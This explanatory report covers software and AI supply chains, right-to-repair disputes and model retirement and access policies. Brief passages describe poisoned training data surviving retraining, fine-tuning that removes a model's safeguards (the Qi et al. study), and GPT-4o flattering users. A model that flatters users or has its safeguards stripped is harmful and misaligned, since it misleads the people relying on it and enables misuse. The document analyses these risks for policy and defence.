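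A public log of releases lets anyone see what a supplier has published, and nobody can delete an entry. Customers' computers can refuse any release that isn't in the log, which makes it hard to send a doctored version to one target in secret. LiteLLM's attacker deleted the records of the release runs about 15 minutes after publication, and an outside log would have preserved the evidence. Since November, LiteLLM has signed its releases with short-lived keys linked to the pipeline's identity, a method that normally records each signature in such a log. LiteLLM no longer has a stored signing key to steal, but someone who took over the pipeline again could still produce a release that looked official.

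Staged rollout limits how many people a bad update can hurt. The supplier sends the update to perhaps 1% of machines, watches for trouble, and continues if there is none. If CrowdStrike had done this on 19 July, about 85,000 computers might have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company later promised to release its content updates in stages. The method works best for faults that appear quickly. SolarWinds' customers ran the backdoor for months without noticing it, so a pause of a few days between stages would have made no difference.

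### How much of this works for model weights?

Amazon Q and LiteLLM are ordinary programs, so their makers can use all of these defences, though someone reviewing an AI tool must now also look for harmful instructions written in plain English. Weights are harder to protect. Customers of a hosted model never receive a file, so they have no signature to check. For people who download an open-weight model, a signature shows where the weights came from and can rule out copies that a third party has altered, but it doesn't show how the model behaves. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o through its own release process, so any signature on it would have been valid.

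Outsiders can't realistically check a leading model by rebuilding it, because they lack the training data and a full training run is very expensive. Even with the same data and code, two runs tend to produce slightly different weights. Thousands of processors add numbers in an order that can depend on timing, and rounding makes the order affect the result. On a computer that keeps only three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each sum rounds down, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. These small differences grow over the vast number of additions in training, so a mismatch between the hashes of the two runs' weights is not evidence of tampering.

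Developers can force operations to run in a fixed order, though this slows training somewhat, and a short fine-tuning run takes little enough computing to repeat on identical hardware. An auditor with access to the data could then confirm that the supplier had trained the update as it claimed. The auditor would still have to judge the data, which determines much of the model's behavior, as source code does in ordinary software. If someone had slipped a few hundred harmful examples in among millions, repeating the training faithfully would reproduce their effect exactly.

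Comparing the old version with the new one is also much less useful for AI models than for ordinary software. A programmer who reviews an ordinary update can list the lines that changed and read them. Comparing two sets of model weights can give billions of small differences, because further training usually changes most of the weights slightly. Researchers can trace some behaviours to patterns inside a model, but they can't reliably tell from such a list whether the new version flatters people or sends more elderly stroke patients to a specialist centre. For now, reviewers have to rely on testing the model's behaviour, even though such tests miss some problems.

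Requiring several people to approve a release works well for AI models too, because it protects the decision to release and doesn't require anyone to understand the weights. If xAI's systems had blocked any edit to Grok's prompt that lacked another employee's approval, the person who bypassed review in May 2025 would have needed an accomplice or control of a second employee's account. Developers could build the same rule into release controls for models.

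Staged rollout also suits hosted models, since a supplier can send a small share of requests to the new version and compare the results. But it only helps if somebody recognises the problem. Flattery is harder to recognise as a fault than a crash, and OpenAI's trial users liked the flattering GPT-4o. Rolling back a hosted model is still much quicker than repairing crashed computers one by one.

### Bad updates and missed updates

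Most of these precautions take time, and customers go without repairs while they wait. NotPetya exploited both trust in updates and delays in installing them. It arrived through M.E.Doc's update server, then spread inside company networks partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier. Firms that had put off Microsoft's update were more exposed.

LiteLLM's users faced the same dilemma within a week. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway*, reported on 14 October that users should patch immediately. On 21 October, anyone who fetched the newest version during an attack got malware. PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that ignores releases less than, say, three days old. A three-day cooldown would have protected users from both LiteLLM attacks, since PyPI removed the malware within three hours each time. But PyPI also warns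 that a cooldown delays urgent security fixes.

This example uses invented numbers to compare the two risks. An organisation installs 100 updates a year. One in 1,000 updates is malicious, and other people discover 90% of malicious updates within three days. Two of the 100 updates fix flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and each day without such a fix brings a 2% chance of a break-in.

| Policy | Expected malicious installs per year | Expected break-ins through unfixed flaws per year | Total |
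|---|---|---|---|
| Install everything at once | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Wait three days for everything | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Wait, except for urgent fixes | 0.012 | 0 | 0.012 |

On these numbers, waiting to install every update is slightly worse than never waiting, and making an exception for urgent fixes is far better than either. Dependabot and Renovate, two popular tools for updating software, make this exception by default. The advantage shrinks if attackers can get their own release treated as an urgent fix. It also shrinks if most customers wait and discovering attacks depends on the few who don't, although security researchers who scan new releases for PyPI reduce that problem.

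Caution about updates can also become a habit that delays fixes. An engineer at the company FutureSearch was the first to flag the March malware, and the company then tended to stay a release or two behind on LiteLLM. It later deployed an old version with a fault that caused billing problems, although LiteLLM's developers had added the fix to their code three weeks earlier.

Suppliers feel the same pressure to move quickly. A LiteLLM release normally needed approval from an account locked to a physical device in the company's office. Days before the October attack, the company let any two engineers start and approve a release instead, so that it could ship bug fixes more often. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have removed the original rule anyway with the owner's token, though that would have left more obvious traces.

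AI is shortening the time people can safely wait before installing a security update. Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry*, warn that attackers with AI agents can use a public patch to work out immediately how to exploit the flaw it fixes. For the most severe flaws, LiteLLM therefore plans to distribute the fix privately before publishing it. This should protect the organisations that get it early, but LiteLLM decides which ones do. Until the fix is published, everyone else unknowingly runs software with a serious flaw, and outsiders can't inspect the fix.

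The supplier of a hosted model makes most of these choices for its customers. Its patches reach everyone at once, but customers usually can't delay a patch for three days to see whether it causes trouble.

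## What does the right-to-repair dispute show?

Makers of tractors and trains can use the software inside to keep control of machines they have sold, much as the supplier of a hosted AI model decides when to patch a service its customers rent. Farmers, railways and independent workshops have fought the makers' control for years under the name "right to repair", meaning an owner's right to fix a product or choose who fixes it.

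### How a maker keeps control after the sale

A modern tractor contains many small computers, called controllers, that run the engine, the transmission and the attachments. The buyer owns the hardware but usually has only a licence to use the software, and some repairs cannot be finished without the maker's own programs.

When a sensor fails, the controller stores a fault code and may cut the engine to low power. A mechanic needs diagnostic software to read the code and may need it again to clear the code after the repair. Makers often pair electronic parts with the machine, so that the controller accepts only parts whose identity numbers it has on record. Until someone uses the maker's software to register the new sensor, the machine may reject it, even if it is genuine. Pairing discourages thieves from stripping machines for parts, but it also lets the maker decide who can complete a repair.

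Some makers can also disable a product remotely. CNN reported in May 2022 that Russian troops had taken nearly $5 million worth of John Deere machinery from a dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine. Some of it went to Chechnya, where the thieves found that someone had locked it remotely. Few owners would object to locking stolen machinery, but the same lock would also work on a customer's machine.

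Other products stop working because the maker closes the servers they depend on. The Humane AI Pin was a $699 badge that answered spoken questions using AI models in the cloud. On 18 February 2025 Humane announced that it was selling most of its business to HP, and ten days later it switched off the servers. It offered refunds only for pins shipped in the previous 90 days. The hardware still worked, but owners could do little with it except check the battery level.

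In *The Future of the Internet* (2008), Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain called products of this kind "tethered appliances", which their makers can keep changing after the sale. He contrasted them with the personal computer, on which anyone could run new software without the maker's permission. Zittrain expected people to choose tethered appliances willingly, because viruses were making open computers unpleasant to use. He worried that others, including courts, would also be able to use the tether. In 2006, after the video-recorder company TiVo won a patent case against EchoStar, a US judge ordered EchoStar to disable the recording function in most of the infringing machines already in customers' homes. An appeals court suspended the order, but EchoStar could have carried it out remotely. Nobody could have enforced such an order against ordinary video recorders, because it would have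 meant collecting millions of them from people's homes.

### John Deere

The tractor maker John Deere became the main target of the US repair movement. Farm Policy News' *Deere Must Face FTC Right to Repair Lawsuit, Judge Rules* (2025) reports the complaint of Jared Wilson, a Missouri farmer who has only the spring to sow and spray his corn and soybeans. Breakdowns have cost him hundreds of thousands of dollars. Only Deere's dealers had the full version of its repair software, though Deere didn't forbid owners to repair their machines.

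The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, sued Deere in January 2025 together with five states. The FTC alleged that Deere makes the only software that can perform every electronic repair on its equipment, and that it unlawfully gained monopoly power over repairs by reserving that software for dealers. Deere replied that it could not monopolise a service it does not directly provide (Raza, 2026, *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment*). Judge Iain Johnston let the case go ahead. A memo from the law firm Paul, Weiss, *FTC Settles Right to Repair Monopolization Case Against Deere*, notes that he did not require the government to fit its theory into an established category of antitrust offence at that stage, because what mattered was the effect on competition.

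The parties announced a settlement on 8 July 2026. For ten years, Deere must offer farmers and independent workshops the repair resources its dealers have, on "fair and reasonable terms". These must let them clear fault codes, pair new electronic parts and restart a machine after an emissions-related shutdown. Deere must also share future tools once more than half of its US dealers have them, and must tell dealers not to retaliate against customers who go elsewhere for repairs. It will pay the states $1 million towards their costs. The order becomes binding only when the judge signs it, and at the end of July the FTC's case page, *Federal Trade Commission, Plaintiff v. Deere & Company, Defendant*, still listed the case as pending.

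Deere had already agreed in April to pay $99 million to farmers who had brought their own claims. The deal involved no finding of wrongdoing, according to AgNavigator's *John Deere to pay $99m in right-to-repair settlement, amid ongoing FTC litigation* (2026). It contains similar promises about repair tools, and the judge gave it preliminary approval in May.

Repair advocates welcomed the FTC's settlement, but Lipton (2026), in *Deere Settlement Is a Win for the Right to Repair*, reported questions about why the Trump administration had not gone to trial. A trial might have produced a ruling that other farmers could use against other makers, while the settlement binds only Deere. Owners get the means to repair their tractors, but Deere still writes the software, decides what the next version will do and controls the update channel.

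### The Newag trains

In 2017 the Polish manufacturer Newag delivered 11 Impuls trains to Koleje Dolnośląskie, a regional railway. When the trains became due for major servicing in 2021, the railway held a tender, and SPS, an independent workshop, beat Newag's bid. Seven months after signing the contract, SPS could not get the trains to start. It hired members of Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, to find out why.

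The researchers copied the software from the trains' controllers and decompiled it into a form that people can read. In *Newag admits*, the journalist Woźniak reports that they found conditions under which a train would lock itself. One was standing still for more than 21 days, which is rare for a train in daily use but normal during a major service planned to take 60 working days. Another was a GPS position inside areas that covered independent workshops. One train, 31WE-015, stopped working from 21 November until 1 December and again from 21 December until 1 January. An independent workshop had been due to service it in November 2021. Techdirt's *Train Maker Sues Hackers For Exposing Dodgy Efforts* adds that replacement parts without an approved serial number triggered some locks. Poland's computer emergency response team considered the findings trustworthy.

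The researchers unlocked most of the trains by changing a stored setting rather than the program, because a modified program would have needed new certification before the trains could legally run. They didn't fix train 31WE-015, whose lock depended on the date and couldn't be removed that way.

Newag denies all of this. Its white paper *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* ("Is Polish rail safe?", 2025) states that the company never built in anything meant to cause breakdowns or keep competitors from servicing its trains. Newag argues that maintenance makes up only about 5% of its business and that unreliable trains would damage its sales. It adds that neither the railway nor SPS ever bought a licence for the control software, and that rail operators, unlike car owners, have no automatic right to use outside repairers. Newag says SPS took on work without the tools for it and then broke into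 a safety system.

The licence argument may explain why SPS struggled, but it does not explain why a train would lock at a rival's workshop or on a set date. Newag had earlier suggested that competitors might have tampered with the software. Yet in its copyright suit against SPS and the researchers, it said they had installed no modified software. Woźniak, an open critic of Newag, points out that the researchers therefore can't have added the locks.

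Newag had a legal reason for making that statement. In Top System, the EU's highest court ruled that the lawful purchaser of a program may decompile it to correct errors, even if the correction involves disabling a function. Newag argues that changing a setting did not correct an error, so decompiling was unnecessary and the ruling does not apply. Woźniak answers that nobody could have known which setting to change without first studying the program.

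The first hearing took place in Warsaw on 28 August 2024. Newag later brought a second suit, and Techdirt puts the two claims at $1.7 million and $1.36 million. Meanwhile, three more trains locked up and Newag at first refused to unlock them, according to *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks* by iFixit, which sells repair parts and campaigns for repair rights. Polish competition and criminal investigators also took up the allegations. In March 2024 the country's anti-corruption bureau began auditing a contract for 17 Newag trains, according to its notice *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units*.

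### What the law allows

Copyright is often the main obstacle for independent repairers in the United States. Section 1201 of the copyright act, which Congress added in 1998, forbids people to bypass a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. Because software counts as a copyrighted work, the ban can apply to owners working on their own machines. The Librarian of Congress may grant exemptions every three years. The current set, which runs from October 2024 to October 2027, allows owners and people they hire to bypass locks to repair cars, tractors, medical devices, many consumer products and, since 2024, equipment such as restaurants' ice cream machines.

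These exemptions are of limited use. Section 1201 separately bans the sale of tools for bypassing locks, and the Librarian cannot lift that ban. A farmer may lawfully break the lock on a tractor, but a company that sold the farmer a program for doing it could be breaking the law. An exemption also doesn't require a maker to supply anything. Some states go further. Colorado passed a law in 2023 that requires makers of farm equipment to supply tools and manuals, and Oregon restricted parts pairing in consumer electronics in 2024.

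The European Union has acted more directly by placing duties on the maker. Directive (EU) 2024/1799, which member states had to apply from 31 July 2026, covers listed consumer goods such as washing machines, refrigerators, phones and tablets. The maker must repair them on request, free or at a reasonable price, even when the seller's guarantee no longer applies. It may not use contract terms, hardware or software to obstruct repair unless it has a legitimate and objective reason, which can include protecting intellectual property. The directive protects consumers, so it would not have helped a railway company.

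Even the US military has had trouble getting repair rights. Navy Secretary John Phelan told Congress in 2025 that six of the eight ovens on the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* were broken, and that sailors had to wait for the contractor to make repairs they could have done themselves. That spring, the Army was told to seek repair rights in its contracts. The House and the Senate each put repair provisions into their drafts of the 2026 defence authorisation act, but contractors argued that these would expose trade secrets and discourage companies from selling to the military. Congress left the provisions out of the final act in December 2025. A very large buyer can demand repair rights when it signs a contract, but has much less leverage once it owns the ship and only one company holds the drawings.

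### The makers' reasons

Makers defend their restrictions on grounds of safety, emissions, security and liability. In *Nixing the Fix*, a May 2021 report to Congress, the FTC found "scant evidence" for most of these reasons.

Safety is the most serious concern. Newag warns that unauthorised work on a train's control system endangers passengers, and it accuses SPS of fitting unsuitable wheels and brake discs in the past. But a railway regulator can require certified parts and software no matter who does the work, and in the Impuls case the certification rules influenced what the researchers were willing to change. The FTC received little data showing that independent repairs injured more people than authorised ones, but its evidence was mostly about products such as phones and cars, so it proves little about trains.

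Emissions are a concern because they harm people who have no say in the repair. Some owners disable exhaust filters to save fuel or avoid breakdowns, and software that restarts a tractor after an emissions shutdown might help them do it. Repairers reply that US rules already let a mechanic disable an emissions control temporarily during a repair, as long as it works again afterwards. Regulators can punish anyone who leaves the control off without denying everyone else the software.

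Makers also say that wider access to diagnostic tools gives attackers more ways in. The FTC found no evidence that independent shops were more careless with customers' data than authorised ones. A workshop can read fault codes and register parts without the private key that signs new software, so a maker can share diagnostic tools and still control which updates the machine accepts.

Makers fear that customers will hold them liable for other people's mistakes. Courts handle such claims in many trades by determining who caused the fault, and the machine's records may help them do so. US warranty law already limits how far a maker can make a warranty conditional on using its own parts and service.

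### From tractors to models

A customer who wanted to repair an AI model would need rough equivalents of the things that farmers have demanded.

| Need | On a tractor | On an AI model | What a customer of a hosted model usually gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | A replacement that the controller accepts | The weights | Nothing |
| Tools | The dealer's diagnostic software | Access to fine-tuning and testing | Sometimes fine-tuning, on the supplier's computers |
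| Manuals | Fault codes and service guides | Documentation of training, safeguards and known faults | What the supplier chooses to publish |
| Unlocking | The ability to pair parts and clear shutdowns | Permission to modify the model and run the result | Whatever the terms of service allow |

People who download an open-weight model get the weights and usually permission to modify them, but often little documentation of how the developer trained the model. Even for these users, fixing a model is only loosely comparable to replacing a part. A mechanic can replace a tractor's faulty sensor and leave the rest alone, but a model's faults seldom sit in a few weights that someone could swap out. A model's faults are also harder to diagnose. Dragon Sector could read the 21-day condition in the train's decompiled program, but an engineer couldn't reliably find a rule like that in a model's weights.

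For hosted models, the comparison fails at an earlier point, because the supplier never sold the model. The right that the EU court recognised in Top System belongs to the lawful purchaser of a program, and customers of a hosted model have no copy to decompile. The same difficulty arose in the US in 2024, when researchers asked for a section 1201 exemption so that they could test generative AI models for bias and other faults. The Register of Copyrights advised the Librarian to refuse. The Register reasoned that the researchers' problems came mostly from companies' control over their own platforms, such as the power to suspend accounts, and that an exemption would not change that.

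The Deere settlement would be hard to copy for a similar reason. It bases what farmers should get on what dealers already have. A hosted model's supplier has no independent dealers who retrain the model for customers, so a rule promising outsiders the same tools as dealers would give them nothing. Matching the tools of the supplier's own engineers would mean giving outsiders the weights, which is much more than Deere's critics demanded.

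A stronger safety argument against giving everyone the means to repair a model is that the same means can remove its safeguards. Suppose the benefits office from the earlier example wants its model to stop refusing to summarise files that mention overdoses. If the refusals come from the weights, the office could fine-tune the model on several hundred properly summarised files. Someone who wanted overdose instructions could use the same method with different examples. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for less than 20 cents, and the model then complied with most harmful requests. Training it on ordinary, harmless data also weakened its safeguards, though less, so even an honest repairer might remove a safeguard by accident.

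An owner who disables a tractor's emissions controls pollutes with one tractor, but a person who removes the safeguards from a capable model can copy the result and pass it on. For a small model that drafts letters, the makers' safety argument is about as weak as the FTC found it to be for phones. It is much stronger for a model that could give real help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and the harm would fall on people who had no part in the repair.

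Some repairs don't require access to the weights. If a separate safety classifier causes the refusals, the supplier can check who the benefits office is and why it needs the change, then relax the classifier for that office alone. If an update has made the summaries worse, the office mainly needs the previous version to stay available, as a farmer might want last year's software back. The supplier could keep that version running with its safeguards intact. It would have good reason to refuse only if it had withdrawn the version because of a dangerous flaw, and the office often couldn't verify that.

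## How do retirement and refusal of service bind customers and exclude rivals?

Suppliers can retire a model that customers still use or refuse to serve a particular customer. Either decision hurts more when the customer has closely adapted its work to the model. Some customers sell AI products that compete with the supplier's own, which gives the supplier a reason to refuse them.

### Switching costs and hold-up

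An organisation gradually fits its work around the model it adopts. Staff write prompts that suit the model, build tests for its usual mistakes and learn which answers to double-check. Managers approve it for particular tasks. If the organisation changes models, it has to repeat much of this work, and the money, time and lost quality involved make up the switching cost.

Economists call the resulting problem hold-up. Before signing a contract, a customer can play suppliers off against each other. Once it has adapted to one of them, that supplier can offer worse terms, and the customer will put up with them as long as leaving would cost more. If a rival offers the same quality at the same price, the most the supplier can add to its yearly price is roughly

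(cost of moving to the rival − cost of staying) / years of remaining use

Suppose a customer needs a model for two more years, and switching suppliers would cost $120,000 while staying would cost nothing. The supplier can then raise its price by almost $60,000 a year before the customer would save money by leaving. When the old model retires, the customer has to test a new one whichever supplier it chooses. If adopting the same supplier's successor costs $100,000, switching costs only $20,000 more, and the supplier can raise its price by only $10,000 a year. Customers are therefore freest to leave when their model retires, and a supplier that only wanted to trap them would keep old models running. Retirement hurts the customer mainly by making it spend the $100,000 at a time the supplier chooses.

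Good measurements of these costs are scarce. In *As AI Models Age Out, Enterprises Pay the Price*, Eddy (2026) quotes an analyst at the research firm IDC who guesses that AI makes modernising an application "10 times harder". More usefully, Eddy reports that companies have to retest old prompts, retrain staff and revise procedures that relied on the old model's behaviour, and that many of the costs appear only after the changeover, in everyday operations.

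Some customers also keep their prompts and tests in the supplier's tools. OpenAI scheduled its store of reusable prompts and its testing platform to close on 30 November 2026, eleven days before GPT-5's retirement. Customers had nearly six months' warning, but they had to move their tests elsewhere just when they needed them to compare GPT-5 with its replacement.

### How much notice do customers get?

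| Supplier | Published minimum notice | Recent examples | After retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants, sometimes two weeks for previews | GPT-5: six months; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1: three months | Requests fail |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days | Requests fail |
| Google | None in its cloud platform's lifecycle policy | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 29 days; Gemini 4 Argon: 14 days | Requests often go to another model |

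In 2025 Anthropic gave users of Claude Opus 3 just over six months' notice before retiring the model. Every time it has set a retirement date in 2026, it has given 60 to 62 days. But it also publishes an earliest possible retirement date for each active model, usually a year after release, so customers can plan well before the formal notice.

OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from its service for developers on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice, half of what it promises for generally available models, and the announcement gives no safety or compliance reason for the shorter period. One complaint on OpenAI's developer forum is that the models will end "without required notice".

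Even six months' notice can be awkward when successors appear quickly. In August, OpenAI's *Deprecations* advised GPT-5 customers to move to GPT-5.6 Sol. By November, the company was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol. A customer who had promptly started testing GPT-5.6 Sol could still use it, but would probably have to move again sooner than one who switched to GPT-6.1 Sol.

Google has retired models the fastest. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash for general use on 13 August 2026, according to its changelog. On 8 October it announced the model's deprecation and started sending its requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash, with no earlier notice in the changelog. In September, Google had written that its 2.5 models were not deprecated and would remain available until further notice. It deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro on 2 November and rerouted its requests on 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release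 Notes*, a copy of Google's announcements. Gemini 4 Argon was Google's most capable model when it came out on 13 October, but from 15 December its requests will go to Gemini 4 Carbon.

These dates apply to Google's service for developers. On its separate cloud platform, Google's policy is to announce a model's retirement date once the next stable version is out, and to block new access to the old version a month before it is retired. Preview models have less protection. A reply to Vu_Thanh_Tung in the Google developer forum thread *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle* promised at least two weeks' notice for previews, but Gemini 3 Pro Preview had received only 11 days.

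Rerouting keeps an application running if its code suits the new model. But a customer who missed the email may unknowingly rely on a model it has never tested, whereas a failed request would have alerted it at once. In *Regarding the deprecation schedule for gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a customer explains that its system uses a Gemini model's output as a strict criterion for decisions, so even minor changes put the whole system at risk. The customer had built the system on a preview version, which Google advises businesses not to do, but specifying a stable version would not have protected users of Gemini 3.7 Flash for long either.

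Sometimes the supplier has no suitable replacement ready. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, the developer of a family wellness app needed its data processed in Canada. Google was moving Gemini 2.5 Flash to limited support in October 2026, on the 20th according to its email and the 16th according to its documentation. The recommended successors ran only in the United States, in the European Union or on a global service. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* show that Gemini 3.8 Flash became available for processing in Canada on 9 November, about three weeks too late for a developer who had to meet either date.

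### A hospital with 40 workflows

Suppose a hospital uses one model in 40 workflows, such as summarising referrals and drafting discharge letters. Before a new model takes over a workflow, clinical staff must check it on past cases, adjust the prompts and approve the result, which takes three person-weeks. With five reviewers, the hospital needs 40 × 3 / 5 = 24 weeks to switch every workflow.

| Notice | Workflows checked in time |
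|---|---|
| 14 days | About 3 |
| 29 days | About 7 |
| 60 days | About 14 |
| Three months | About 22 |
| Six months | All 40 |

With 60 days' notice, the hospital would have to suspend the other 26 workflows, run them on a model nobody has checked, or find nine more qualified reviewers immediately. It could check more workflows by starting as soon as the successor comes out. If that were two months before the notice, the reviewers could finish about 28.

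The work also recurs. Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* says the company has deprecated most models about a year after release. A hospital that had to repeat the work every year would spend nearly half its reviewers' time on it.

This calculation depends most on the three person-weeks per workflow. If the hospital kept a good set of past cases and automated most of the testing, it might need only one. All 40 workflows would then take eight weeks, just inside the 60 days. Better preparation can therefore help a customer as much as a much longer notice period, though a small clinic may not be able to afford that preparation.

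### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users missed the older model's tone and protested, and OpenAI soon restored the model for paying subscribers. Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, promised ample notice of any later retirement.

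On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, which gave users 15 days' notice. Business and education customers could use it until 3 April inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers who used the chat version in their own software had three months, though they used it relatively little compared with the newer GPT-5.1 models, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. OpenAI's published notice periods are for developers, so ordinary subscribers had only Altman's promise to rely on.

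OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that it wanted to focus on the models most people use. The percentage understates demand because it seems to be a share of all ChatGPT users, including those on free accounts, who could not select GPT-4o. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. ChatGPT already had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so 0.1% probably represented hundreds of thousands of people.

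OpenAI may also have had a safety reason to retire GPT-4o. It had to roll back the model's flattery in April 2025, and some of the people who wanted the model back may have wanted that trait.

The protest gave users about six more months with the model. OpenAI also credits their feedback with making GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 warmer and easier to customise. But subscribers could not keep the model once the company decided that enough of them had stopped using it.

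### What preserved weights leave out

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences it expressed about future models. Its stated reasons include the loss to users and researchers when a model is retired, and possible risks to safety and to the models' welfare.

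Keeping a retired model's files is cheap. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a cloud company will store for about $50 a month. The commitment to keep them matters because deletion would be irreversible, but it doesn't give customers a model they can use. Anthropic hopes to make past models available again someday but has set no date. Even if it does so, a customer who wanted the old behaviour back might also need the old system prompt, classifiers and other software.

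When a company retires a model, researchers lose the ability to repeat and correct each other's work. Chen and colleagues compared two 2023 versions of GPT-4 on prime numbers alone, and critics could then test composite numbers as well because OpenAI still offered both versions. OpenAI shut down the March version on 26 March 2026 and scheduled the June version to end on 23 October, so nobody can now test both on new questions through its ordinary service. Researchers can use saved answers to check the original calculations, but those answers would not have shown how the models handled composite numbers. Someone asked on OpenAI's forum in October for archived answers from a retired version of GPT-3.5 and had received no replies a month later.

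### Why suppliers retire models

Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. To answer quickly, a model needs its weights loaded in the memory of specialised chips, which then can't serve anything else. If one copy occupies 16 chips that rent for $3 an hour each, it costs about $420,000 a year, however few people use it. A dependable service needs spare copies, often in several regions. A large supplier could afford this for a few old models, but when chips are scarce, it also has to turn away customers who want newer ones. Its engineers must keep the old models working with current software, and older models may have weaker safeguards.

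Suppliers have alternatives to a complete shutdown. In September 2026, Google limited its 2.5 models to existing users, which saved capacity for a while without forcing anyone to move. OpenAI invites some developers to ask its sales team about dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. This could rescue a hospital that had run out of time to switch models, but the hospital would be negotiating with the only company that could help, close to a deadline that company had set. Hold-up is most likely in this kind of situation.

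Retirement affects customers with fine-tuned models even more. OpenAI retires a fine-tuned model along with the model it was based on, and on 6 January 2027 existing customers will lose the ability to start new training. A company with its own version of GPT-4.1 will lose that version on 14 January. It could take its training examples to Google, which opened fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash for general use in November 2026, but it would have to test the new model from scratch.

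### Refusing to serve a rival

Windsurf was a start-up that sold a coding assistant, and many of its users chose to run it on Claude. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of the start-up's direct access to Claude. Windsurf's chief executive complained that Anthropic had given less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic wanted to keep its limited computing power for lasting partners.

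*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, points to another possible motive. Anthropic sells its own coding assistant, Claude Code, and had an interest in weakening competitors. Later events fit Kaplan's explanation somewhat better. After OpenAI's purchase fell through in July, the start-up Cognition bought Windsurf, and Anthropic restored Windsurf's access even though Cognition's coding agent also competes with Claude Code. Whatever the motive, Windsurf had little time to protect its business from a dispute between two much larger companies.

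Ramzanali and Rajan report that Anthropic later restricted xAI's use of Claude through the coding tool Cursor, blocking a customer of its own customer.

A supplier may worry that a rival will copy its model by collecting many of its answers and training on them, which can reproduce some of the model's abilities for much less than they originally cost. This is a good reason to watch how a company like xAI uses Claude, but a weaker reason to refuse a start-up that only builds applications. A supplier could also reduce the risk by limiting how many answers one account may collect.

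Security is another common reason for closing accounts, and few people object to suppliers turning away criminals. But one person's misuse can cut off others who reach the model through the same reseller. In November 2026, a Google Cloud label that resellers can attach to each end user's requests became generally available. The label helps Google act against the individual instead of the reseller's whole project.

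### The case for neutrality

Ramzanali and Rajan want the law to forbid suppliers from discriminating unreasonably between similar customers in price, speed or quality of service. The supplier's own applications would count as customers, so Anthropic could not give Claude Code faster service than a competing tool. The idea comes from net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not favour some websites' traffic over others'.

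Much of Ramzanali and Rajan's argument concerns conflicts of interest. For example, OpenAI's start-up fund has invested in Harvey, a legal technology company that uses OpenAI's models. OpenAI therefore has a reason to treat Harvey better than other legal start-ups, and they find nothing in current law to prevent this. They have no evidence that OpenAI has done so. A competitor would find it hard to prove that it was getting slower or slightly worse service, since customers can rarely tell which part of a hosted system has changed.

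The rule would have been difficult to apply to Windsurf. Before the takeover reports, Windsurf was in much the same position as other coding start-ups, so a sudden refusal would have looked discriminatory. If OpenAI had bought it, a regulator would have had to decide whether Anthropic must supply its main competitor. Ramzanali and Rajan accept some refusals as legitimate, such as denying service to terrorists or slowing down spammers, but a regulator would still have to decide much of what "unreasonably" covers.

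Scarce chips make equal treatment harder. Suppose a supplier can handle 100 units of work, its own application needs 60, and two competing applications need 40 each. Equal treatment would give each application about 71% of what it needs, or 43 units for the supplier's and 29 for each competitor's. Without the rule, the supplier could take all 60 and leave the competitors to share 40. The rule would protect competitors, but it would also make selling to them less attractive. A supplier might respond by keeping its best model for its own products, and it is unclear whether the proposal would prevent that if no outside customer had access.

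It would cause fewer problems to impose a narrower duty, requiring suppliers to give existing customers a fixed period of notice except in cases of misuse or danger. Under that rule, Anthropic could still have stopped serving Windsurf, but the start-up would have had months instead of days to arrange an alternative.

### How far does competition limit this power?

Critics of such rules argue that rivals already keep suppliers in check. According to figures that Ramzanali and Rajan take from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, OpenAI's share of business spending on access to models fell from about half at the end of 2023 to 27% by 2025. By then Anthropic had 40% and Google 21%. If OpenAI's customers had been completely trapped, it probably would not have lost its lead so quickly.

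These shares show that new business went to OpenAI's rivals, but not how many existing customers managed to leave. Spending on models more than doubled in this period, much of it on new coding tools. When a market doubles, a supplier with half of it can keep every customer, sell each the same amount as before, and end up with a quarter.

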